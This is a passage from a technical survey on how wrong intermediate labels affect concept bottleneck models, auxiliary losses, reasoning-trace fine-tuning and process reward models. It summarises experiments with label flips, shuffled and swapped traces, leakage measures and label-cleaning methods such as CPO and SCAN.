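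Because a linear f adds up weighted concept scores, mistakes on important concepts are especially harmful. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes an alternative that compares the whole set of scores with a typical profile for each class. It was more robust when researchers corrupted a trained model's concept scores, though that is a different test from training on wrong labels. When Park and colleagues tried a more complex f with two layers, it did slightly worse than the linear one.

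### Why flipped concepts hurt more than flipped answers

Park and colleagues also replaced species labels with random other species. This did little damage, while flipping only the concept labels did almost as much damage as flipping both kinds of label. They attribute the difference to f being simple, with too little capacity to memorize wrong labels.

The same error rate does more harm in concept labels than in species labels, though, because the right species is far easier to pick out. When 40% of yes-or-no concept labels are flipped, a concept that is present gets "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. When 40% of species labels change at random, the right species still appears 60% of the time, and each of the 199 wrong ones appears about 0.2% of the time.

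If a share e of concept labels is flipped, J is 1 − 2e, and telling a present concept from an absent one takes roughly 1/J² times as many labels. That is about 1.6 times as many at 10% flips, 2.8 at 20%, 6 at 30% and 25 at 40%, where J is 0.2. CUB has 5,994 training images, about 30 per species. With 40% flips, they provide roughly as much information as 240 clean images, or about one per species. AwA2 has hundreds of images per animal, and the independent model trained on it still named 77% of animals correctly at 30% flips.

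On this account, random label flips leave the model with too little data but don't teach it a wrong concept. Training on more images should then repair much of the damage, which an experiment could test by varying the number of images at a fixed flip rate.

When many items share the same true label, taking a majority vote before training can also correct errors. If labels are flipped independently on each photograph, a vote over 30 photographs of a species restores more than 99.9% of its labels when 20% are flipped, and about 86% when 40% are. Without voting, the independent model scored 24 percentage points lower when trained on labels with 20% flipped. Voting doesn't help if the labeler makes the same mistake on every photograph.

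### How far corrections can repair the model

If someone corrects every concept, g no longer affects the answer and any remaining mistakes come from f. Park and colleagues found that, with these corrections, the independent CUB model names 99.8% of species correctly if its training labels were clean. At flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, accuracy falls to 98.4%, 95.7%, 89.4% and 53.1%. At 20%, f is still nearly as accurate as with clean labels, so most of the model's uncorrected errors come from g. At 40%, f has also learned badly, and even with perfect concepts the model is less accurate than one trained on clean labels and given no corrections.

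Correcting every concept is rarely practical, so it matters which ones are corrected first. With 20% of training labels flipped, correcting five randomly chosen concepts raised accuracy from 50.3% to 56.2%, while correcting the five the model was least certain about raised it to 71.2%. Correcting the ten least certain concepts raised it to 82.0%. With 40% flipped, ten corrections raised accuracy to only 10.7%. People also make mistakes when correcting, and a few wrong corrections reduced accuracy more in models trained on flipped labels than in the model trained on clean labels.

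Developers who know how the answer follows from the concepts can write f themselves, which protects it from label errors. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares a written rule with a learned f and an ordinary network on boards of digits, with up to 30% of the answer labels flipped. The model with the written rule was the most accurate. A written rule would also work for the bakery problem, since the takings follow from the concepts by arithmetic, but it would not fix a g that predicts 34 leftover rolls.

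### Sharpness-aware training

Park and colleagues tried to make g more robust with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Ordinary training optimizes network weights only for a low loss, whereas SAM also optimizes them for a loss that stays low when the weights change slightly. SAM tends to limit how closely a network fits individual wrong labels.

On CUB, SAM raised task accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2% with 20% of labels flipped, but only from 4.0% to 5.0% with 40% flipped. On AwA2 with 40% flipped, it raised accuracy from 41.9% to 46.5%. SAM's gain on CUB was larger with clean labels, at 4.7 points, than at either noise level, so much of its benefit there seems to come from better training in general. SAM also isn't clearly better than other methods designed for noisy labels. On CUB with 30% flipped, SAM scored 26.6%, while symmetric cross-entropy, which adds a term to limit the influence of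 wrong labels, scored 27.0%.

### Treating labels as preferences

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss instead. Its method, Concept Preference Optimization (CPO), adapts a way of training language models on pairs of outputs where one is preferred to the other. CPO assumes that the dataset's label is better than the model's current guess, but not that the label is correct.

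For each concept, CPO draws a guess from the model's own predicted probabilities and compares it with the label. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the labeled value. With no prior preference between "yes" and "no", there are two cases:

- The guess matches the label, with probability p. The loss is log 2, a constant, so the model doesn't change.
- The guess differs from the label, with probability 1 − p. The loss is −log p, the same as ordinary cross-entropy.

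Cross-entropy therefore pushes the concept's raw score toward the label with strength 1 − p, while CPO pushes with an average strength of (1 − p)². If a white-bellied bird is labeled as not having a white belly, and the model already gives that wrong label a probability of 0.9, cross-entropy pushes with strength 0.1 and CPO with an average strength of 0.01. CPO thus does much less to increase the probability of a label the model already rates as likely, which should reduce memorization of wrong labels.

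CPO weakens the updates from correct labels in the same way, so the model ends up less certain overall. Suppose a share e of labels is flipped and the model can't tell which, and let q be the probability it assigns to the true value. Cross-entropy settles at q = 1 − e. CPO settles where the updates from correct and flipped labels balance, at (1 − e)(1 − q)² = e × q². At 20% flips, q is 0.80 with cross-entropy and 0.67 with CPO. Both are above one half, so the model still predicts the true value in either case.

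Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels change CPO's gradient (the direction and size of its updates) no more than they change cross-entropy's. This result is weaker than it may sound, because multiplying cross-entropy by one half would also satisfy it by shrinking every update, including those from correct labels. The evidence for CPO therefore comes mainly from the paper's experiments.

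In those experiments, the researchers trained joint models on CUB, AwA2 and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. They flipped individual concept labels at rates from 10% to 40% and report that CPO consistently reduced the loss of performance. They also altered labels within groups of related concepts, as when an annotator mistakes red wings for brown. The CUB results for this second test, with the clean result for comparison, were:

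| Groups altered | Species right, cross-entropy | Species right, CPO | Concept AUC, cross-entropy | Concept AUC, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 80.0% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 74.1% | 79.6% | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 71.9% | 79.3% | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 68.1% | 78.4% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 68.2% | 78.0% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

AUC is the chance that an image with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. CPO's lead in task accuracy grows from about 5 points to about 10 as more labels are wrong, which suggests that it helps with wrong labels and isn't just a better loss in general. On AwA2, though, both losses reached about 88% task accuracy when 40% of the concept labels were wrong.

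Wrong concept labels harmed the model's concept predictions more than its final answers. With CPO on CUB, accuracy at identifying birds fell by only 2 points, but concept AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.70, so the concept scores became much weaker predictors of the attributes they are named after.

### Leakage

Leakage is information about the answer that the predicted concept scores carry but the true concepts do not. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as

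I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here c stands for the true concepts, ĉ for the predicted scores, y for the answer and H for uncertainty. Leakage is how much the scores reduce uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the true concepts.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) illustrates it with handwritten digits. The model must classify a digit as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". Both are false for a 7, so they don't determine whether it is odd or even. But the scores might be 0.08 and 0.01, because this 7 looks a little like a 3, and f can learn to use such small differences. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches f would remove them.

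High concept accuracy does not rule out leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained two models on images of simple 3D shapes, giving the concept loss ten times as much weight in one as in the other. Both predicted concepts and answers almost perfectly. Replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones did not hurt the model with the higher weight, but it lowered the other's task accuracy by 67 percentage points, because that model's f depended on details of the predicted scores that the true labels don't contain.

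The same researchers identify four causes of leakage: too little weight on the concept loss, scores that can hold more information than is needed to represent the concepts, a set of concepts that doesn't determine the answer, and an f too simple to compute the answer from the concepts. All four can occur even when every concept label is correct.

Leakage is closer to a bypass, like the side branch of an auxiliary loss, than to gaming the labeler by winning approval for wrong concepts. It resembles gaming in that the model satisfies the concept loss without making the answer depend only on the named concepts. But the concept labels only mark whether a concept is present or absent, and a leaking model can predict that correctly. The answer loss encourages leakage because the leaked information can make the answer more accurate.

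Some leakage may be useful. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real concept sets are usually incomplete, so a model without leakage loses accuracy. He trained models on CUB with only 22 concepts. An independent model identified 47.6% of species correctly. A model with 500 extra unlabeled values alongside the concepts identified 73.3%, predicted the concepts about as well, and responded better to corrections. To achieve this, he added a loss that trains f to answer correctly when the true concepts replace the predicted ones.

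Parisini and colleagues treat a poor response to corrections as a sure sign of leakage, but point out that some models leak and still respond well. They therefore would not accept a good response as proof that the concepts mean what they should. Espinosa Zarlenga's added loss also needs trustworthy concept labels, because with wrong labels it trains f on the wrong values, much as independent training does.

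### Whether wrong labels increase leakage

The evidence that random flips increase leakage is indirect. Parisini and colleagues did not include label errors among the causes they tested. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) examines how a network's internal evidence lines up with its concepts, but explicitly excludes corrupted labels.

Park and colleagues' joint models provide the strongest hint. With 40% of labels flipped on CUB, the joint model got 57.3% of concepts right, not far above a coin toss, but identified the species correctly 50.1% of the time, where guessing would give 0.5%. On AwA2 it got 57.4% of concepts and 81.7% of animals right. The concept scores evidently carried a good deal of information about the answer that didn't match the concept names.

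Alternatively, the scores may still have ranked images correctly, and only the cut-off was wrong. The AUC figures from Penaloza and colleagues make this less likely, since AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off. When 40% of groups were altered, their cross-entropy model reached an AUC of only 0.65 but still named 68% of species correctly. Neither team measured how much information the scores carry beyond the true concepts, so the amount of leakage is unknown.

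Random flips in the concept labels may increase leakage because they weaken the consistent part of the concept signal by the factor J, while the answer labels can remain correct. In a joint model, this should work much like giving the concept loss less weight, which Parisini and colleagues showed increases leakage.

### Systematic errors and labels written by models

Most of these experiments inject errors at random, but real labelers' errors are seldom random. A few experiments give the errors some structure. Park and colleagues flipped neighboring concepts together, or only concepts within a group such as wing color, and saw broadly similar damage. Penaloza and colleagues made flips more likely where the original annotators had been less confident. Species accuracy was then 79.3% with CPO and 73.3% with cross-entropy. In all of these tests, though, which labels are wrong still depends on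 chance, so the same mistake doesn't recur on every image of a species.

Labels written by language models come closer to that. Park and colleagues had ChatGPT assign the CUB attributes to each species, and report that its labels agreed with the human ones only 21.8% of the time. Guessing yes-or-no labels would produce much higher agreement, so the figure probably measures something narrower, such as overlap among the attributes marked present. A model trained on ChatGPT's labels still named 68.5% of species correctly, compared with 74.3% for one trained on human labels. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by almost three times as much.

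Task accuracy probably stays fairly high because the wrong labels are consistent. If ChatGPT gives every photograph of a species the same attributes, the model can learn to identify the species from them even when many are wrong. Task accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the label errors. A birdwatcher who corrects a wrong attribute could make the species prediction worse, because the correction moves the scores away from the pattern that f learned for that species. More photographs labeled in the same way would only reinforce that pattern.

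*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) examines concept labels produced by vision-language models. It finds that poorer labels are associated with lower concept accuracy, more leakage and concepts that are harder to separate from one another, though how strongly depends on the dataset. This is more direct evidence that wrong labels increase leakage, but the paper compares families of models that may differ in more than their labels. It recommends using the vision-language model's confidence during training and asking people to label the concepts that model handles badly.

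## Training on extra intermediate losses and on faulty written reasoning

With an auxiliary loss, training minimizes

L(θ) = L_answer(θ) + λ × L_intermediate(θ)

where θ stands for the network's weights and λ sets how much the intermediate targets count. If some targets are wrong, a small λ can limit the damage, though how well it does so depends on the network.

### How far wrong targets move the weights

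Suppose the weights θ* fit both the answers and the correct intermediates. Let h be the network's prediction of an intermediate. Its training target is the correct value plus a systematic error δ, which depends on the input, and a random error ε, which averages zero. With a squared loss, these errors add −λE[(δ + ε)∇h] to the gradient at θ*, where ∇h is how the prediction changes with each weight and E is the average over the data. The ε part averages out. The δ part generally doesn't, so the weights move until the two losses balance. To first order, they settle at

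θ − θ* ≈ λ (H_A + λH_Z)⁻¹ E[δ∇h]

H_A and H_Z are the curvatures of the answer loss and the intermediate loss. They measure how sharply each loss rises as the weights move away from its minimum.

For small λ, the shift is proportional to λ. Suppose the model in the bakery problem must use a single number both as the count of leftover rolls and as the basis of its answer. The loss on the answer is lowest when this number is the correct 24, the targets for the count are all 34, and the two losses have equal curvature. The number settles at (24 + 34λ)/(1 + λ), which is 24.9 when λ is 0.1, 29 when λ is 1 and 33.1 when λ is 10. More data with the same mistake doesn't change these values.

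More data reduces the effect of random errors, which move the weights in no consistent direction. With n examples, the shift is roughly proportional to λ/√n, so a hundred times as much data cuts it to a tenth. Random flips of yes-or-no labels also weaken the useful part of the loss. Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, the average loss on flipped labels equals J times the loss on the true labels, plus 1 − J times a loss that pulls every prediction toward the same constant. If J is 0.7, the true labels count as if λ were 30% smaller.

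In large networks, a small λ may protect less than the example suggests. Where the answer loss is nearly flat, H_A is close to zero, and even a small λ lets wrong targets move the weights almost all the way to the values that fit those targets. This hardly changes accuracy on the training answers, but it might change answers to unfamiliar questions.

In a bottleneck, the same mistake always changes the answer. If the model computes the takings as 144 dollars plus 1 dollar per leftover roll, predicting 34 leftover rolls instead of 24 makes its answer 178 dollars instead of 168. A network that predicts the number of rolls in a side branch can predict 34 and still answer 168.

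### Hidden layers and algorithmic hints

Auxiliary losses became popular in image recognition around 2014, when very deep networks were hard to train because the learning signal weakened as it passed back from the output. Google's researchers attached two extra classifiers to the middle layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, weighted their losses by 0.3, and removed the extra classifiers after training. These classifiers predicted the same label as the final output, so this kind of deep supervision needed no new labels and introduced no new labeling errors.

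Networks that learn algorithms need new targets for the intermediate steps, called hints, but a program can produce exact hints by running the algorithm. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) describes training on hints and outputs together as common practice, and says that hint predictions help researchers study whether a network follows the intended algorithm.

Even exact hints can reduce accuracy. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) found that training with hints mostly made final answers worse on inputs unlike the training data. According to *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* (2023), hints made networks follow the algorithm's steps more closely but helped output accuracy less.

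Rodionov and Prokhorenkova compared training with and without hints on 18 tasks, using inputs of up to 16 elements for training and 64 for testing. Their improved network, trained without hints, beat the standard network trained with hints on 14 tasks. The improved network kept the part that normally predicts hints and feeds them back, but they applied no loss to it. They also made other changes, so hints alone don't explain the difference. However, the standard network also scored higher without hints than with them on 12 of the 18 tasks, though some of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs. On heapsort, the standard network scored 32.1% with hints and 68.5% without them, and the improved network scored 90.7%.

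One reason may be that a network's best method differs from the textbook algorithm. On insertion sort, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found that the network trained with hints updated its predictions roughly in sequence, while the one trained without hints reached almost all its final predictions in the first few steps. The θ* in the formula above may therefore not exist, because the weights that give the best answers may not be able to reproduce the algorithm's states. Correct hints can then pull the network away from those weights, much as wrong hints would.

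Hints can help when training uses them differently. Hint-ReLIC, the method in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, trains a network to form similar internal representations for inputs that lead to the same next step of the algorithm. In Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's comparison, Hint-ReLIC beat their improved network, which was trained without hints, on 14 of the 17 tasks for which both had results. When they added their own similar loss, which needs no hints, their network overtook Hint-ReLIC on sorting.

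### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Training on answers alone can fail for language models that reason in hidden vectors. Wei and colleagues studied Coconut, a method that gradually replaces written steps with hidden vectors. Its accuracy generally rose as they increased the number of vectors from one to four, then collapsed to 12.5% at five. The failed model's vectors had become nearly identical, and they mostly encoded numbers and had lost operators such as plus and minus. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also concludes that training on answers alone is not enough to produce meaningful hidden steps.

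Wei and colleagues got better results with SIM-CoT, which ties each vector to a written step. On GPT-2, a small language model, it raised Coconut's accuracy on grade-school problems from 36.6% to 44.8%, slightly above the 42.7% of a model that writes out its steps. It improved less on CODI, a stronger method that copies a hidden state from a model that writes its steps, gaining 0.6 points on GPT-2 and 3.0 points on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on the Llama model was still well below that of written reasoning (64.1% against 71.7%).

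A model may also ignore its hidden vectors when it answers. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, removed the vectors from trained models or added enough noise to swamp them. Without the vectors, a small Llama model trained with CODI still solved about 30% of grade-school problems. On a set of logic puzzles, three of the four methods, including SIM-CoT, did about as well without the vectors as with them. The exception was CoLaR, which trains each vector to match a compressed version of the written tokens. Its accuracy fell to about chance on the puzzles and almost to zero on the grade-school problems.

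Wrong targets should therefore do more harm in a model like CoLaR, whose answers depend on the vectors, than in one that can answer without them. Few researchers seem to have tested this by corrupting hints or hidden-step targets. Cui and colleagues added their noise after training. Wei and colleagues trained on 385,000 problems generated with GPT-4, and these may well contain mistakes, but their main experiments did not vary the error rate. To test the effect directly, researchers could corrupt a known share of the step targets, once at random and once systematically, and train at several values of λ each time. There is more evidence on written reasoning, where researchers have corrupted the targets in several ways.

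### Written traces as targets

Fine-tuning on written solutions uses the same objective, with tokens (words or pieces of words) as the targets:

L = −Σ log p(trace token) − Σ log p(answer token)

Each probability depends on the question and all the earlier tokens. If all tokens are weighted equally, the length of the trace plays the role of λ. With 198 trace tokens and 2 answer tokens, 99% of the terms come from the trace.

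A written trace falls between a side branch and a bottleneck, because the model can base its answer on the trace, the question or both. During fine-tuning, the model reads the reference trace, including any mistakes, before predicting the answer. Suppose the trace wrongly gives 34 leftover rolls. If the reference answer is still the correct 168, the model learns to give an answer that doesn't follow from the trace. If the reference answer is 178, which follows from the mistake, the model learns reasoning that is consistent but wrong.

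Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested both cases. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K solutions in which a program had planted an error, such as a wrong operator or a made-up number, and usually carried it through the later steps. They varied the type of error, its position, the share of corrupted solutions and whether the final answer was right, which gave 361 configurations, including one with no planted errors. A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was correct.

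With clean solutions, the model solved 43.6% of the test problems, compared with an average of 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. This average exaggerates the effect of wrong steps, because two thirds of the corrupted configurations had wrong final answers. Wrong steps followed by the right answer reduced accuracy least, and right steps followed by a wrong answer reduced it most. Errors in the first equation hurt more than errors in the last.

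Made-up numbers did less damage than the other kinds of error. This partly fits the first-order analysis, since the program drew these numbers at random but swapped operators by a fixed rule. However, calculation errors did more damage than made-up numbers even though the program also drew their size at random.

*Shape of Thought* (2025) found that fine-tuning on model-written solutions with wrong final answers can work better than fine-tuning on human-written solutions. It attributes this partly to style, which is closer to what the model being trained would write itself, and notes that many of the steps are still correct. So testing whether correct steps matter at all requires traces with no valid reasoning about the problem.

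### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained language models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a 30-by-30 maze. Before giving the path, each model wrote a log of A*, a search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first. Because the log follows strict rules, a program can check every step. In the "swapped" condition, each maze came with its own correct path but the log of a different maze.

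They trained on 500,000 mazes of a single type and tested on five types. The table shows the share of mazes for which the model found a legal path to the goal:

| Training mazes | Trace | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
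| Random walls | Correct | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

Models trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid log, but they found paths about as often as models trained on correct logs, and sometimes much more often. On random-wall mazes, they still did better when Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the training from a different random start, although their lead shrank from 33 points to 22.

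They also trained on mixtures of correct and swapped logs, using 50,000 mazes. Accuracy fell when they swapped a small share of the logs, then recovered as the share approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A model trained on a mixture may learn to rely on the log, which lowers its accuracy whenever it writes an irrelevant one. If every log is irrelevant, the model would learn to find the path from the maze alone.

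### Shuffled and swapped traces in arithmetic

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, ran a similar experiment on iGSM, a benchmark of computer-generated grade-school problems. One problem describes how many manatees live in each salt marsh and how many organs of each kind a manatee has, then asks for the number of organs in a marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so every value lies between 0 and 22. A program checks that each step uses the right quantities and correct arithmetic, and that the trace ends with the quantity the question asks for.

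The researchers trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with up to 23. The models differed only in their training traces. Some learned from clean traces, some from traces swapped between problems, and one from answers alone. For the rest, the researchers shuffled the tokens in the first part of every trace. Shuffling the first 10% of sentences affected 21% of the tokens, because the shuffled part always ended at the end of a sentence.

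The results by number of operations, in percent of answers correct, were:

| Training trace | 4 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 77.8 | 67.8 | 58.0 |
| 10% shuffled | 100.0 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 78.5 | 69.6 | 60.1 |
| 30% shuffled | 100.0 | 95.4 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 37.3 | 31.2 | 27.8 |
| 50% shuffled | 98.6 | 90.7 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 16.8 | 14.6 | 15.0 |
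| 75% shuffled | 98.8 | 51.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 100% shuffled | 89.5 | 12.9 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| None | 100.0 | 58.2 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 18.1 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Swapped | 100.0 | 36.6 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 16.9 | 16.8 | 17.4 |

A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, so scores near that level show little ability. The models with 75% or more shuffled score even lower on the harder problems, mostly because they never stop generating text.

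Shuffling 10% of the sentences made no clear difference. At 23 operations, the model trained on shuffled traces did slightly better than the one trained on clean traces, but this is well within the noise, since two training runs on clean traces differed by ten points there. None of the shuffled model's traces passed the checker, but this makes the damage look worse than it is, because the opening block can't pass and most of the trace after it is ordinary reasoning.

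The shuffled block still contains the names and values that the later steps need, so computing them still helps a model trained to reproduce the block. In one of the researchers' examples, the model trained with 30% shuffled wrote an unreadable block, then used two correct values from it to solve the problem. In another, it took the wrong value from the block and got the answer wrong.

A swapped trace contains no information about the problem, and a model trained on such traces seems to learn to write a stock trace. One of these models correctly answered two different problems about animals, even though its reasoning for both was nearly identical and was about canned peas and chicken wings.

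Training on swapped traces also gave lower accuracy than training without traces. At eight operations, the swapped model scored 66.4% and the model without traces scored 84.6%. The gap is 22 points at ten operations but only about five at 15, which is roughly how much the swapped model's accuracy can vary between training runs. One possible reason for the lower accuracy is that most of the training loss came from trace tokens that the model could not predict from the problem, so the answer made up only a small share of the loss.

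### Why the maze and arithmetic results differ

Swapped traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes by more than 70 points compared with no trace, but lowered it in arithmetic. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the tasks need different numbers of sequential steps. A language model can do only a limited amount of sequential computation before it writes its next token, so it must write down intermediate results during a long calculation. Harder iGSM problems need longer calculations, while the unfamiliar mazes differ mainly in layout. This explanation fits the results on arithmetic problems with four operations or fewer, where the models with swapped traces or no trace did about as well as the one with clean traces.

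The form of the answer may matter too. An iGSM problem has a single number as its answer, whereas the model answers a maze by writing a path one move at a time, so it can do part of the sequential work while answering.

The maze study's baseline was also unusually weak. The small model trained without traces solved only 10% of Wilson mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a much larger model that had already learned from general text:

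| Trace | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

Here swapped traces did slightly worse than no trace on three maze types and much worse on a fourth. This pattern is closer to the arithmetic result. Correct traces were clearly better than swapped ones on depth-first mazes. The large benefit of irrelevant traces may therefore occur only in small models that struggle to learn the task from answers alone.

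Testing models trained on swapped traces on mazes that need longer searches would help to separate these explanations. Valmeekam and colleagues report accuracy by search length only for a model trained on correct traces. Its accuracy fell from 67.8% on searches as long as those in training to 16.2% on the longest. If sequential computation explains the difference, accuracy should fall faster with search length for a model trained on swapped traces than for one trained on correct traces.

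### Right answers with invalid reasoning

A model trained on clean traces can still produce invalid reasoning. When Puduppully and colleagues' clean model answered 15-operation problems correctly, its trace was invalid only 0.5% of the time. That share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations, 12.5% at 21, 21.4% at 22 and 31.6% at 23. Training for twice as long raised accuracy at 23 operations by only half a point, and 29% of correct answers still had invalid traces.

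About half of the 750 invalid traces at 23 operations would pass a check of only the format and the arithmetic. In nearly all of these, a step used the wrong quantity. Usually that quantity happened to equal the right one, or a later multiplication by zero removed the error. Such coincidences are common when there are only 23 possible values, so the share of invalid traces that pass could be lower in ordinary arithmetic. The other half mostly broke the format, which a program could detect easily.

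Training data can also produce features of a trace that look like good planning. Models trained on the shortest valid traces almost never computed a quantity they didn't need. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on valid traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces for 15-operation problems avoided unnecessary quantities. When they changed only the question at the end of a problem, the model trained on clean traces sometimes computed quantities that were needed only for the original question.

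Rewarding correct answers can restore a model's accuracy without fixing its reasoning. After fine-tuning, Misra and colleagues trained each model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several solutions to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average, using a reward based on the final answer. Average accuracy returned to about 60% at every level of corruption, and the worst configuration ended less than two points below the model fine-tuned on clean solutions.

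The fine-tuning may mainly have taught the model a usable format. GRPO without fine-tuning reached 35.0% answer accuracy. Fine-tuning first on eight short examples of incorrect addition raised this to 69.3%, compared with 60.9% for eight examples of correct addition. Misra and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answers, so their results don't show whether the model's steps became valid.

Valmeekam and colleagues did check the steps. GRPO raised the accuracy of their swapped model on Wilson mazes from 83.3% to 99.5%, but none of its traces became valid. GRPO also raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces of random-wall mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Someone who needs only the path would prefer this second model after GRPO, but its traces became a worse guide to whether the path came from a valid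 search.

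## Training a process reward model on noisy step labels

A process reward model (PRM) learns to reproduce its labels. When those labels come from rollouts, it learns to predict how likely the completer (the model that continues the solution) is to reach the right answer from a given step, not whether the step is right. Training on more data of the same kind won't change this.

### What the loss estimates

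The PRM's cross-entropy loss on step t is −sₜ log rₜ − (1 − sₜ) log(1 − rₜ), where rₜ is its score and the label sₜ can now be anywhere from 0 to 1. If a group of steps that the PRM can't distinguish has average label m, and the PRM gives them all the score r, their average loss is −m log r − (1 − m) log(1 − r), which is lowest at r = m. With enough data and capacity, the PRM therefore scores each step at the average label of steps like it.

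Let q be the probability that a rollout from the step reaches the right answer. Soft labels, which record the share of rollouts that succeed, average q. Hard labels, which pass a step if any of K rollouts succeeds, average 1 − (1 − q)^K. The table shows the scores that the PRM approaches for four steps, with assumed values of q:

| Step | q, and score with soft labels | Score with hard labels, K = 8 |
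|---|---|---|
| Right, easy problem | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, easy problem | 0.50 | 0.996 |
| Right, hard problem | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Wrong, hard problem | 0.005 | 0.04 |

Under both kinds of label, the wrong step on the easy problem scores far above the right step on the hard one, because the completer often recovers from the wrong step but often fails the hard problem even after a right step. The right step still scores higher within each problem, but no single cut-off separates right steps from wrong ones across both.

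Zhang and colleagues also distinguish a PRM, which judges the current step, from a value model, which predicts future success. In their terms, Monte Carlo labels train a value model. The repairs below are meant to make its scores better reflect whether the step is correct.

### SCAN: adjusting for what the completer can solve

SCAN, the method of Ding and colleagues, cleans Monte Carlo labels without help from a stronger model. It relies on the completer's self-confidence, which is the share of its own attempts at a problem that succeed. The procedure has five steps:

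1. Sample 64 or 128 solutions to each problem and calculate the self-confidence, SC.
2. On problems with high self-confidence, treat solutions with right answers as correct throughout, without running rollouts.
3. For solutions with wrong answers to such problems, run eight rollouts from each step in turn, and stop at the first step from which none succeeds. This is the predicted first error.
4. Label the predicted error 0. Label each of the two steps before it min(c/SC, 1), where c is the share of its rollouts that succeed. Label all earlier steps 1.
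5. Train the PRM on these labels with cross-entropy.

Suppose the completer solves the bakery problem 80% of the time. Step three contains the error, 96 − 72 = 34, but three of eight rollouts continuing from it still reach the correct answer. One of eight succeeds after step four, and none succeed after step five. The predicted error is therefore at step five, two steps late. Ordinary hard labels would mark the wrong subtraction as correct, but SCAN divides the step's rollout success rate by the completer's 80% solve rate and labels it 0.375/0.8 ≈ 0.47.

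Dividing c by the completer's self-confidence (SC) makes labels from weak and strong completers more comparable. It doesn't help when the completer nearly always repairs a mistake, because c is then about equal to SC and the wrong step gets a label near 1.

The researchers used ProcessBench, which has human labels, as a stand-in for their training data. SCAN reduced the share of mislabeled solutions from 56.2% to 19.1% with a Llama completer and from 51.8% to 29.4% with a Qwen completer. Some of this improvement presumably comes from leaving out problems that the completer rarely solves.

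A PRM trained on 197,000 SCAN solutions reached an average F1 of 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for one trained on the human labels of PRM800K. On OlympiadBench, the SCAN model located more errors (44% against 36%) but approved only 48% of the correct solutions, while the PRM800K model approved 87%. The SCAN model may still be scoring steps by the completer's chance of reaching the correct answer, which is low on hard problems even after a correct step.

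SCAN's second step adds false positives of its own, since a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) tested this kind of error on a PRM trained from labels for whole solutions. The researchers replaced 5% to 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones still labeled "correct". F1 on ProcessBench tended to fall as the share rose, though they describe their method as robust to these error rates.

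### Discounting rollouts that repair the step

Xie, Xu and colleagues address the repair problem more directly in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. For every successful rollout, a language model judge uses the problem, the step and the continuation to check whether the continuation had to correct the step. If it did, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. This would happen, for example, if a rollout continued from "96 − 72 = 34" with "wait, that should be 24". The usual rule for hard labels then applies to the remaining successes.

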